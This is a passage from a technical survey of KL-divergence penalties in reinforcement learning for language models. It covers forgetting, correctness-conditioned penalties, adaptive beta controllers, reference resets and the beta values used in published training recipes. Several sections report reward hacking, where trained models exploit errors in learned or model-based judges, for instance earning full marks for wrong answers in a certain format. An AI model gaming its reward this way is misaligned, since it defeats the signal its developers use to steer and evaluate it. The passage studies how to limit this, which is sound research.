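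GRPO produced similar gains and losses at β = 0.05 and β = 0 for every combination of model and task except the Llama models on instruction following. The penalty was evidently not the main reason these runs forgot so little. But a penalty can prevent little forgetting when the unpenalised run barely forgets, so this result doesn't show that a penalty would be useless in a run that forgets more.

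A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests why learning on-policy can leave old abilities intact. They represented an old ability and a new task as two bell curves. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old ability to reach the new task, and reinforcement learning lost slightly more overlap with the old ability than imitation did (0.70 against 0.64). When the policy had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place. Imitation drew probability away from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. The second case is probably the better analogy for a language model, which has many kinds of behaviour.

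The data need not be completely fresh. Supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most or all of it.

The severe forgetting in the first case is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. The initial model's correct answers are samples from the filtered model, so the oracle experiment suggests that imitating them should cause very little forgetting. The toy network may have learned its target distribution closely, whereas a language model trained on a limited number of long answers at a high learning rate may end up far from the distribution that produced them. Chen and colleagues also report that divergence from the initial policy did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

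### When the penalty applies to the wrong prompts

Other experiments found serious forgetting under reinforcement learning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often used benchmarks older than the model, which the model may have seen in pretraining and may therefore retain easily. They assembled five recent tasks for models that read images: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on these tasks in sequence. For each run, they calculated average accuracy across the tasks twice, first using each task's score just after training on it, then using the scores on all five at the end.

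Without a KL penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO averaged 59.3% new-task accuracy and 48.5% final accuracy on the five tasks. With the penalty, it averaged 58.7% and 52.2%, so the penalty lowered new-task accuracy by 0.6 points and raised final accuracy by 3.7. Training without the penalty also reduced the model's average on a wider set of image benchmarks from 59.5% to 53.1%.

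Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the penalty does not reliably reduce forgetting, because it did not improve final accuracy consistently across model sizes. Even at 4 billion parameters, nearly all of the gain came from navigation, where final accuracy was 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it. On the other four tasks, the average difference was a quarter of a percentage point.

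Their explanation is that GRPO measures the penalty on prompts from the current task, while forgetting comes from changed behaviour on earlier ones. They prove a limit on the damage:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average forward divergence per token on the old task's prompts, so H · D is the total divergence for a full-length response. With a pass/fail reward, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points only if this total is at most 0.02 nats, and above 2 nats it allows any loss. The bound is far too loose for choosing β, but it identifies divergence on the old prompts as the quantity to control. Divergence on new prompts can substitute for it only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

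Developers often no longer have the old prompts, so Luo and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need them. It penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Compared with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, this method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3% and lowered its new-task accuracy by only 0.3 points. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, so the gain depended on which weights were protected.

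### Anchoring only the correct answers

When developers have prompts from the earlier task, they can measure the penalty on those. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat, with a reward model scoring the chat responses. The model at the end of the mathematics stage served as the reference policy. During chat training, the penalty applied only to a stored set of at most 512 mathematics prompts, not to the chat prompts.

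Without any penalty, chat training reduced average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 45.9% to 4.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 58.6% to 35.0% at 1.7 billion, and from 69.8% to 56.0% at 4 billion. This is much more forgetting than Chen and colleagues saw under reinforcement learning. The gap could exist because the chat runs went through their prompts at least five times, because they used a learned reward, or because part of the mathematical skill came from a stage only 200 steps long. The skill may also be fairly easy to recover, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can bring back abilities that a model seems to have lost.

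The same paper proposes a narrower penalty called correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, its forward divergence from the policy splits into three parts:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(success rates) + p · KL(right answers) + (1 − p) · KL(wrong answers)

The first part of the KL penalty penalises any change in the success rate, even an improvement. The second penalises changes in the relative odds of different right answers, and the third does the same for wrong answers. CoKL penalises only the divergence between the two models' distributions over right answers.

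In the earlier example, a model solves a problem by algebra 6% of the time and by exhaustive search 4% of the time. If training raises these to 60% and 40%, the usual penalty measures 2.3 nats of drift and CoKL measures none. If the policy instead drops search and always uses algebra, its CoKL penalty is infinite in theory. For a policy that can represent any distribution, the optimum under CoKL is the filtered model at every positive β, whereas the optimum under the usual penalty approaches that model only as β shrinks to zero.

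The researchers sampled eight answers to each stored problem from the reference policy and discarded any problem with no correct answer. Training then raises the probability of the stored correct answers and lowers the probability of correct answers that the current policy gives. These adjustments cancel out when both sets of answers contain the same mix of solutions. If the current policy fails all eight of its own attempts at a problem, training only raises the probability of the stored answers, which helps the policy relearn the solution.

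Dropping the second adjustment leaves plain imitation of the stored answers. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, imitation preserved mathematical ability almost as well as CoKL, with 52.2% accuracy compared with CoKL's 52.5%. Dropping the first adjustment removed nearly all the protection. Most of the benefit therefore comes from continued practice on the old task, which InstructGPT also got from the pretraining text.

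### What a change in β gains and loses

The table shows the gains and losses from raising β from zero to a tuned value, for CoKL and two ordinary KL penalties. It gives each run's improvement in chat score as a share of the unpenalised run's improvement, and its difference from the unpenalised run in mathematics accuracy. The researchers tuned the ordinary penalties on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used the same values at every size.

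| Model | Penalty on stored mathematics prompts | Chat improvement kept | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Usual direction, β = 0.001 | 85% | +30.2 points |
| 0.6B | Forward direction, β = 1 | 93% | +31.7 points |
| 0.6B | CoKL, β = 1 | 101% | +32.3 points |
| 1.7B | Usual direction, β = 0.001 | 102% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | Forward direction, β = 1 | 98% | +17.1 points |
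| 1.7B | CoKL, β = 1 | 101% | +17.5 points |
| 4B | Usual direction, β = 0.001 | 78% | −32.4 points |
| 4B | Forward direction, β = 1 | 102% | +6.3 points |
| 4B | CoKL, β = 1 | 104% | +6.2 points |

For the smallest model, raising the forward penalty's β from 0 to 1 reduces the chat improvement by 7% and recovers 31.7 of the 41.8 points that the unpenalised run lost in mathematics. For the largest model, the same change does not reduce the chat improvement and recovers a little under half of the mathematics loss. The trade-off is clearer between positive values of β. When the researchers tried 0.1, 1 and 10 with CoKL on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a large β restricted chat learning and a small one weakened mathematics.

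The same β can have very different effects under different penalties. For a model that starts at 1% success, the optimal success rate under the forward penalty is 90% at β = 0.1 and 10% at β = 1. Under the usual penalty, the corresponding rates given earlier are 99.6% and 2.7%.

The usual penalty made the 4-billion-parameter model worse on both tasks. The researchers chose its β of 0.001, the smallest value they tried, using a model less than half the size, so a different value might have worked better.

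The chat column may also overstate how much the penalty hurts chat performance. Its scores come from the same reward model used in training, so a lower score could partly reflect less reward hacking. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged a sample of responses without seeing the scores, it agreed with the reward model on about 75% of the comparisons that were not ties.

The mathematics scores probably overstate the penalty's benefit, because the penalised runs included mathematics at every step of chat training and the unpenalised runs included none. A run that mixed a few rewarded mathematics problems into chat training would separate the effect of the penalty from that of practice, but the paper does not include one. The extra work also slows training. On the smallest model, the first step took 205 seconds without a penalty, 293 with the usual penalty and 323 with CoKL.

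## Fixed coefficients, adaptive controllers and moving references compared

Developers can control drift by keeping β fixed, letting a controller adjust β until the policy reaches a target KL, changing β on a schedule, or periodically replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Small experiments with language models leave it unclear whether an adaptive β works better than a fixed one. The evidence for reference resets is stronger. In summarisation experiments, resets improved responses more than any lower β tested, but they also remove the limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

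### A price for drift or an amount of it

A fixed β determines how heavily training penalizes drift from the reference. Under ideal training, the policy moves away from the reference until another nat of KL divergence would add less than β to the average reward, so the total drift depends on the task. If the developer sets a target KL instead, an adaptive controller has to find the β that produces that amount of drift. Each β corresponds to one divergence under ideal training, so a developer could reach the same policy either way.

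A fixed β and an adaptive controller behave differently when the task or the reward changes. If a grading program starts giving −1 for a wrong answer instead of 0, a policy trained at a fixed β drifts further, whereas a controller would double β and keep the drift the same. The controller does worse when there is little to gain from drifting. A model that already passes half the time needs to drift only 0.69 nats to pass every time. With a target of 6 nats, the controller would keep lowering β until the penalty had practically vanished, and the drift beyond 0.69 nats would not improve the pass rate.

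| Method | Chosen in advance | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | The reward that each extra nat must earn | Total drift |
| Adaptive controller | Total drift | β |
| Schedule | β at each stage | Total drift |
| Reference resets | β, and when to reset | Drift in each round and in total |

Like a fixed coefficient, a schedule sets the penalty's strength without regard to measured drift, but it changes that strength during the run. Tang and colleagues used a simple schedule, removing the penalty for the second stage of training. In Dymetman's small example, starting with a strong penalty and then relaxing it helped the policy keep a variety of right answers, which is a reason to schedule the penalty that way.

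### The adaptive controller step by step

Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds were hard to compare when they ended at different divergences. The controller first calculates how far the measured divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

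It then multiplies β by a factor close to 1:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy has drifted 9. The relative error is 3/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the divergence stays above 7.2 nats, β rises by 2% at every update and doubles after about 35, since 1.02³⁵ ≈ 2. Closer to the target, β changes less, rising by 1% at 6.6 nats and staying the same at 6. Without the clip, a single outlier batch measured at 60 nats would raise β by 90%.

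Because each update multiplies the last value, β keeps changing until the divergence matches the target. Its starting value therefore matters little in the end, but it can matter early in training. The policy and the reference are identical at first, so the error is at its lower limit and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 200 updates to drift 6 nats, β will have fallen to less than 2% of its initial value. The policy will probably overshoot the target, and restoring β will take about another 200 updates. Ziegler and colleagues trained on about 1,950 batches in their style tasks, which is enough if β changes once per batch. A shorter run might end before β has settled.

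Developers also have to choose the controller's target divergence, and a suitable target depends on response length. If responses grow longer during training, as they often do in reasoning models, the total divergence rises even when the drift per token is constant. The controller then raises β, although the policy's style may not have changed.

### PPO's rule of doubling and halving

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed an earlier controller in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They offered this adaptive penalty as an alternative to clipping because they found it hard to choose one β that suited different problems, or even different stages of the same problem. Their rule doubles β when the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, halves it when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

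With a target of 6 nats, the rule used by Schulman and colleagues would leave β unchanged while the divergence was between 4 and 9 nats, and would double it at 9.1. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues takes about 35 updates to double β. The faster response suits the first rule because it is meant to limit the size of each update. Schulman and colleagues measured divergence from the policy just before the update, with targets between 0.003 and 0.03 nats, so their rule does not limit the total distance from the starting model.

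"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared fixed and adaptive KL penalties with clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using three seeds for each. Scores were rescaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The best adaptive setting averaged 0.74 and the best fixed β averaged 0.72. Fixed values of β from 1 to 10 all scored between 0.69 and 0.72, so the adaptive rule made little difference on these tasks. Clipping scored 0.82, and training with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. The experiment tested ways to limit the size of each update to small robot controllers, so it is only indirect evidence about anchoring a language model to a reference.

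### When the penalty takes over

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter Pythia model to give helpful and harmless answers, once with the controller of Ziegler and colleagues and once with no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model reached a high reward at a very large divergence. With the controller, the reward began to fall partway through training, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the policy drifting so far that the penalty grew to dominate the reward.

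The controller's delay could make this problem worse. If the divergence stays more than 20% above its target for 200 updates, β grows 52-fold. By the time the policy responds, the penalty may be strong enough to undo useful learning along with the excess drift.

But this result comes from one small model and one seed, and Zhu and colleagues compared the controller with no penalty, not with a fixed β. They also saw some instability without the controller, and PPO became more stable in larger models. Their method, APA, uses a fixed coefficient and controlled drift more steadily than PPO in most of their experiments. However, APA also replaces PPO's loss, so the improvement can't be credited to the fixed coefficient.

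### Why a higher β can mean more drift in DPO

In DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, β also affects the size of each update. Let M be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βM), where σ is the logistic function, and its gradient is proportional to

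β · σ(−βM)

At the start, M is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so doubling β doubles the first update. As M grows, σ(−βM) shrinks faster when β is higher. For a single pair, β = 0.2 gives a larger update than β = 0.1 until M reaches about 9 nats, and a smaller one after that.

In a long run, the higher β limits drift. If people choose the preferred response 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when βM = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the margin M is about 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 11 nats at β = 0.2. A short run, however, can drift more at a higher β. Optimisers such as Adam weaken β's effect on early updates, because they divide each gradient by its recent typical size.

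Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, argues from this gradient formula that a high β causes excessive drift and that with a low β the model learns too little from ambiguous pairs. Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. The slow loop raises β when the smoothed divergence exceeds a target and lowers it when the divergence is too small. The slow loop works only if a higher β reduces drift, which contradicts Chai's claim about a high β.

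DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons against a fixed β and 86% against a gradually changing β, with two language models as judges. The experiment was very small. Chai trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, with one seed. The slow loop has little time to act in such a short run. Even if the divergence stayed 50% above the target throughout, β would rise only from 0.1 to 0.18.

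The advantage may also have come from a higher β rather than from adjusting it. Chai tried fixed values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest worked best, so an even higher one might have done better. The fast loop often raises β above 0.2 if batches are uncertain enough, since its formula triples β at a batch entropy of 0.5.

The judges' results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the preliminary test on 50 prompts, the fixed β of 0.2 beat the untrained model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO did no better, at 87%. On a set of safety prompts, it beat the untrained model in only 30.5% of comparisons, though it did better than the fixed β.

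In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adapt β more finely, choosing a separate value for each preference pair. They report better results on general chatbot benchmarks than existing ways of relaxing the penalty. When Chai compared DualLoop-DPO with this method, one judge preferred DualLoop-DPO 91% of the time and the other 64%.

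### Moving the reference

In a reference reset, developers train for a while with a KL penalty, then replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. The penalty, which measures drift from the reference, drops to zero at that moment and grows again as the policy moves away from the copy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, credits the 2025 ProRL project with introducing the technique to keep long training runs with verifiable rewards from stalling.

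NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run used GRPO with β = 0.0001 and took about 16,000 GPU hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers reset the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

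| Area | Improvement over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% |
| Programming | 13.9% |
| Logic puzzles | 54.8% |
| Science | 25.1% |
| Instruction following | 18.1% |

The recipe that produced these gains also changed the clipping, the choice of prompts, the response length and the reward, so the gains don't measure the effect of the resets alone. The transition from the first stage to the second is more informative, because validation scores had started to fall and rose again after a reset under the same settings. But the fresh optimiser, rather than the new reference, could have caused the recovery.

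*Scaling Up RL* attributes the stalls to the KL term increasingly dominating the loss, and the survey gives the same reason. With such a small β, gradual, ordinary drift seems unlikely to have this effect. According to the formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the penalty contributes β · (π_ref/π − 1) to the gradient at each token, while the reward typically contributes around 1 under GRPO. If the policy favours a token more than the reference did, the penalty contributes at most 0.0001. It matches the reward only when the policy samples a token that is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. Such tokens could cause sudden spikes in the measured divergence, and the NVIDIA researchers did reset after spikes.

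The researchers also disagree that long reasoning makes the penalty unnecessary. They think this argument applies mainly to base models without instruction tuning. Their model could already reason coherently at the start, and they found that a small penalty stabilised training and kept the model's responses varied.

### A theoretical case for resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that training with a fixed reference can stall for a different reason. In their theorem, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. They then train it with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, using exact gradients to eliminate sampling noise. The average reward rises throughout, but the best answer first becomes exponentially rare, and the policy needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This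 happens at every strength of the KL penalty, including zero.

The average reward can rise while the best answer becomes rarer. Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1 and has probability 0.17, a slightly worse answer earns 0.9 and has probability 0.5, and 33 worthless answers earn 0 and have probability 0.01 each. The average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE changes each answer's logit, the unnormalized score behind its probability, in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the slightly worse one. The second answer's logit grows so much faster that the best answer becomes less likely once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

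A strong penalty toward the original model would limit the policy's loss of good answers, but it would also prevent the policy from reaching a high reward. A penalty weak enough to allow a high reward acts only after the best answer has become very rare. Resetting the reference model between rounds lets developers use a strong penalty in each round and still make progress over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that this works efficiently for models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features.

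The result is probably most relevant to graded rewards. On a single pass/fail problem, every correct answer is a best answer, so the average reward can't rise while the chance of a best answer falls. A policy trained on many problems could still get worse at some of them as its overall success rate improves. Real language models also learn far more than a final layer, so the theorem is a reason to try resets but doesn't show that they help.

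### Resets compared with a lower β

If each round of training reaches its optimum, resetting the reference between rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After i rounds the total factor is exp(i · r/β), the same as after one round with a penalty of β/i. For a model that starts at 1% success on a pass/fail task, five rounds at β = 0.5 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, which succeeds 99.6% of the time.

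*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, tests whether this equivalence holds in practice. The researchers used a learned reward model to train four models to summarise Reddit posts, and replaced the reference model every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model then compared the summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won, with β tuned separately for the two methods.

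| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model helped three of the four models considerably, and the best β was much higher with resets. For Pythia 1B, the search range for β was 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

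They then tried to reproduce the benefit for Pythia 1B without moving the reference. Using a lower β from the start did not match resets at any value they tried. A schedule that used β/i in round i, which should give the same optimal policy as resets after each round, did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. With β set at 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, the proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, roughly as the theory predicts. The gold reward was much higher with resets, so the two methods had found different policies.

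In the sweep by Ono and colleagues, the best β for Pythia 1B gave a win rate of only 21%. With a fixed reference, Ackermann and colleagues reached 62% on the same task using β values between 0.01 and 0.1, a range the sweep skipped. Other differences in training may have contributed, but a coarse sweep can evidently make the KL penalty look much less useful than it is.

Resets did not help DPO in the same experiments; they changed its win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit.

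### Penalising steep gradients instead

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets help by leading the policy to flat regions of the reward, where small changes in the model's weights barely affect its score. A sharp peak often reflects an error in the proxy, because the true quality of a response should not change so abruptly. For example, a judge model may give a wrong answer full marks only when it has a particular format. After each reset, the researchers saw the gradient rise and then shrink once the reward levelled off, while the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Longer rounds gave better results but needed more compute.

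They then encouraged flatness directly with gradient regularisation, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient. To estimate the effect of this penalty, they calculated the gradient, shifted the weights slightly along it, and calculated it again on the same responses. The method needs no reference policy. In one test, it increased policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

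The researchers compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 nano judged how well Qwen2.5 models followed general instructions. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early based on its win rate in training.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
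| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, while resets had no consistent advantage over a tuned KL penalty. In two more repeats of the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters, resets beat the ordinary penalty once and lost to it once. Resets did best with the most accurate reward model, where they also beat gradient regularisation. Training with the KL penalty scored 4 to 9 points higher than training without it, even though the researchers stopped both early. This is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty does no more than stop a run early.

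On grade-school mathematics with a program checking answers, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2%. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers instead, training without a penalty led to severe reward hacking, and the accuracy of a model the same size as the judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The trained model reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. The mathematics comparison somewhat favours gradient regularisation because the researchers used a single, untuned β of 0.05. They also warn that gradient regularisation gives no protection when the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, as it might be if it always preferred longer answers.

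### What a reset gives up

With a fixed reference, the penalty measures distance from the original model. Resetting the reference makes it measure distance from a later copy, which may already be far from the original, so small drifts can add up to a large one. The table shows this for the earlier case of a model that starts at 1% success and trains to the optimum in each round at β = 0.5.

| Round | Success rate | Drift during the round (nats) | Drift from the original model (nats) |
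|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The policy drifts by at most 0.42 nats in any round, and the drifts over the five rounds add up to less than 1 nat, but the final policy is 4.56 nats from the original. A developer who monitored only the current penalty would greatly underestimate the total drift.

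On a pass/fail task, the ideal drift can't exceed 4.6 nats for this model, however many rounds it trains. With a learned reward, there may be no such limit. If the reward is normally distributed under the original model, each round adds the same amount of reward, but the total drift grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each round drifts half a nat from its own starting point, ten rounds drift 50 nats from the original model. Each round also brings the policy closer to maximising the proxy alone, including its errors. Resets may delay reward hacking by steering the policy toward regions where the proxy is more accurate, but nothing in the method prevents it in the long run.

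Resets also weaken the penalty's protection against forgetting. If the model has lost an ability by the time of a reset, the new reference lacks it too, and the penalty discourages the model from recovering it. The timing used in *Scaling Up RL* makes this a practical concern, because developers who reset after validation scores have fallen could copy a damaged policy. They can reduce the risk by choosing a checkpoint from before the decline and testing it on abilities outside the training tasks.

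After developers stop using the original model as the reference, they could still use it to measure total drift. Occasionally scoring a batch of responses with it would take little compute, and they could stop training or return to an earlier copy if the drift became too large. To preserve particular abilities, they could add a second penalty on stored old prompts with the original model as its reference, as in the forgetting experiments that used earlier mathematics problems this way during chat training.

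## What published training recipes show about choosing β

Before 2025, published values of β were typically a few hundredths. Most reasoning and agent recipes since then have used a thousandth or zero. It is harder to tell how much weaker the penalty became, because the same β can restrain a model very differently in different training programs. Few developers explain their choice or publish a sweep of β values, and some values come from an earlier recipe or a library's default. The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seldom disclose β for their current models, so the published values come almost entirely from open models.

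### The published values

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 has unusually good support, because Ouyang and colleagues chose it from a sweep that people rated. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, lists a β of 0.04 among its settings without reporting a sweep or giving a reason. Although the task was mathematics, a learned reward model scored the answers, so the usual argument for a penalty still applied. The researchers also tried retraining the reward model partway through and replacing the reference with the current policy each time, so reference resets predate ProRL.

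Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for the TRL training library, lists settings for reproducing many later papers. It gives a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning stage used rule-based rewards, and for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. It gives zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, though the GSPO figure comes from a comment in a code repository rather than from the paper. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a KL penalty, but its β is unpublished.

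Developers who removed the penalty give different reasons. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, contains the statement about accelerating improvement that Lambert quotes, but no comparison of runs alongside it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and lower memory use. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal, lists β = 0.0 among its settings without explanation, though Lambert, a co-author, has said that his team tried a small penalty and found that it lowered the reward. Some recent work keeps the penalty, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which uses a frozen copy of the initial model as its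 reference.

| Recipe | Year | β | Reward | Support or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 0.02 | Learned model | Sweep with human ratings |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | 0.04 | Learned model | None beside the value |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0.001 | Rules | None quoted by Hugging Face |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | 0 | Answer check | Runs with and without a penalty |
| DAPO | 2025 | 0 | Answer check | Long reasoning must move far from the start |
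| Dr. GRPO | 2025 | 0 | Answer check | Checker stays accurate; saves memory |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 2025 | 0.0001, with resets | Mostly checks | Stability and varied responses |
| *Reasoning Curriculum* | 2025 | 0 | Answer check | Exploration |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | 2026 | 0 | Pass/fail verdicts | Faster improvement |
| *TMAX* | 2026 | 0 | Task tests | None beside the value |

Reporting a single β per model can also be misleading, because developers often run several stages of reinforcement learning with different rewards. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), the Korean company NAVER describes training first with verifiable rewards, then to control the length of reasoning, and then with RLHF. GLM-5 went through reasoning, agent and general stages, and the statement about removing the penalty concerns the reasoning stage. The general stage used learned reward models among other signals, and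 GLM-5's developers acknowledge that such models are easier to exploit. We therefore can't infer from a β of zero for reasoning how a developer handled the stage where reward hacking was the greater risk.

### Reward scale and the division by σ

Values of β are hard to compare, most simply because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. InstructGPT's 0.02, for example, applies to the raw score of one particular reward model.

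GRPO removes the dependence on scale by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, σ, but it creates another. The division applies to the reward and not to the penalty, so training maximises

r/σ − β · KL

Multiplying by σ does not change which policy is best, and gives

r − βσ · KL

GRPO divides advantages by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt, so a KL coefficient of β acts like a coefficient of βσ used with the raw reward. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)).

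| Success rate | σ | β = 0.04 acts like |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.001 |

β = 0.04 acts like 0.02 on a problem that the model solves half the time, and like 0.004 on one that it solves 1% of the time. The effective penalty therefore changes as the model learns, rising fivefold between 1% and 50% success and falling again as success approaches 99%. These figures apply to tasks with an answer check. DeepSeek's runs used scores from a learned reward model, which would have had different standard deviations.

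The calculation no longer holds when every response in a group gets the same reward. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 about 53% of the time. That question would then provide no reward signal, but the penalty would still apply, so the update would only pull the model back toward its reference. Many programs now discard such groups, as Ivison and colleagues did, which would also remove this pull.

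Programs differ in whether they divide by σ. The options in Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, a guide to another training library, include dividing by the standard deviation of the group or of the whole batch, and not dividing. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives easy and hard questions in the same update the same effective β. Ivison and colleagues subtracted the group average without dividing. They used no KL penalty, but if they had, its β would have applied to the raw reward.

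### Where the penalty enters, and how length counts

InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO normally adds it to the loss after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, σ. If GRPO subtracted the penalty from the reward first, dividing by σ would scale both the reward and the penalty, so a β of 0.04 would have roughly the same strength relative to the original reward at every success rate.

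Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also affects which tokens it discourages. A penalty in the reward can discourage an early word because of the drift from the reference model that follows it. In the usual GRPO loss, the penalty acts on each token separately, given the tokens before it, so it doesn't penalize an opening phrase for leading to an unusual style later in the response.

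Response length can also make β values hard to compare. For a 1,000-token response, subtracting β times the total drift from the reward applies a penalty 1,000 times larger than subtracting β times the average drift per token. GRPO's loss also averages over tokens, but it averages the reward term in the same way, so the two divisions cancel and β still weighs reward against roughly the total drift of a response.

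DeepSeekMath used a β of 0.04 and limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and allowed 32,768. β therefore fell by a factor of 40 while the maximum length rose by a factor of 32. If the drift per token were the same, the total penalty on a response of maximum length would be only about 20% smaller for R1. This comparison is rough, because actual responses were probably shorter than the limits and the drift per token may have differed, but it shows that the smaller coefficient did not necessarily mean a much weaker penalty on long answers. A β of zero, however, removes the penalty at any length.

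### Estimating the KL divergence

Training programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator can change the effect of β. The simplest estimator is the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), which can be negative for a single sample. *DeepSeekMath* uses another, in which q stands for π_ref/π:

q − log q − 1

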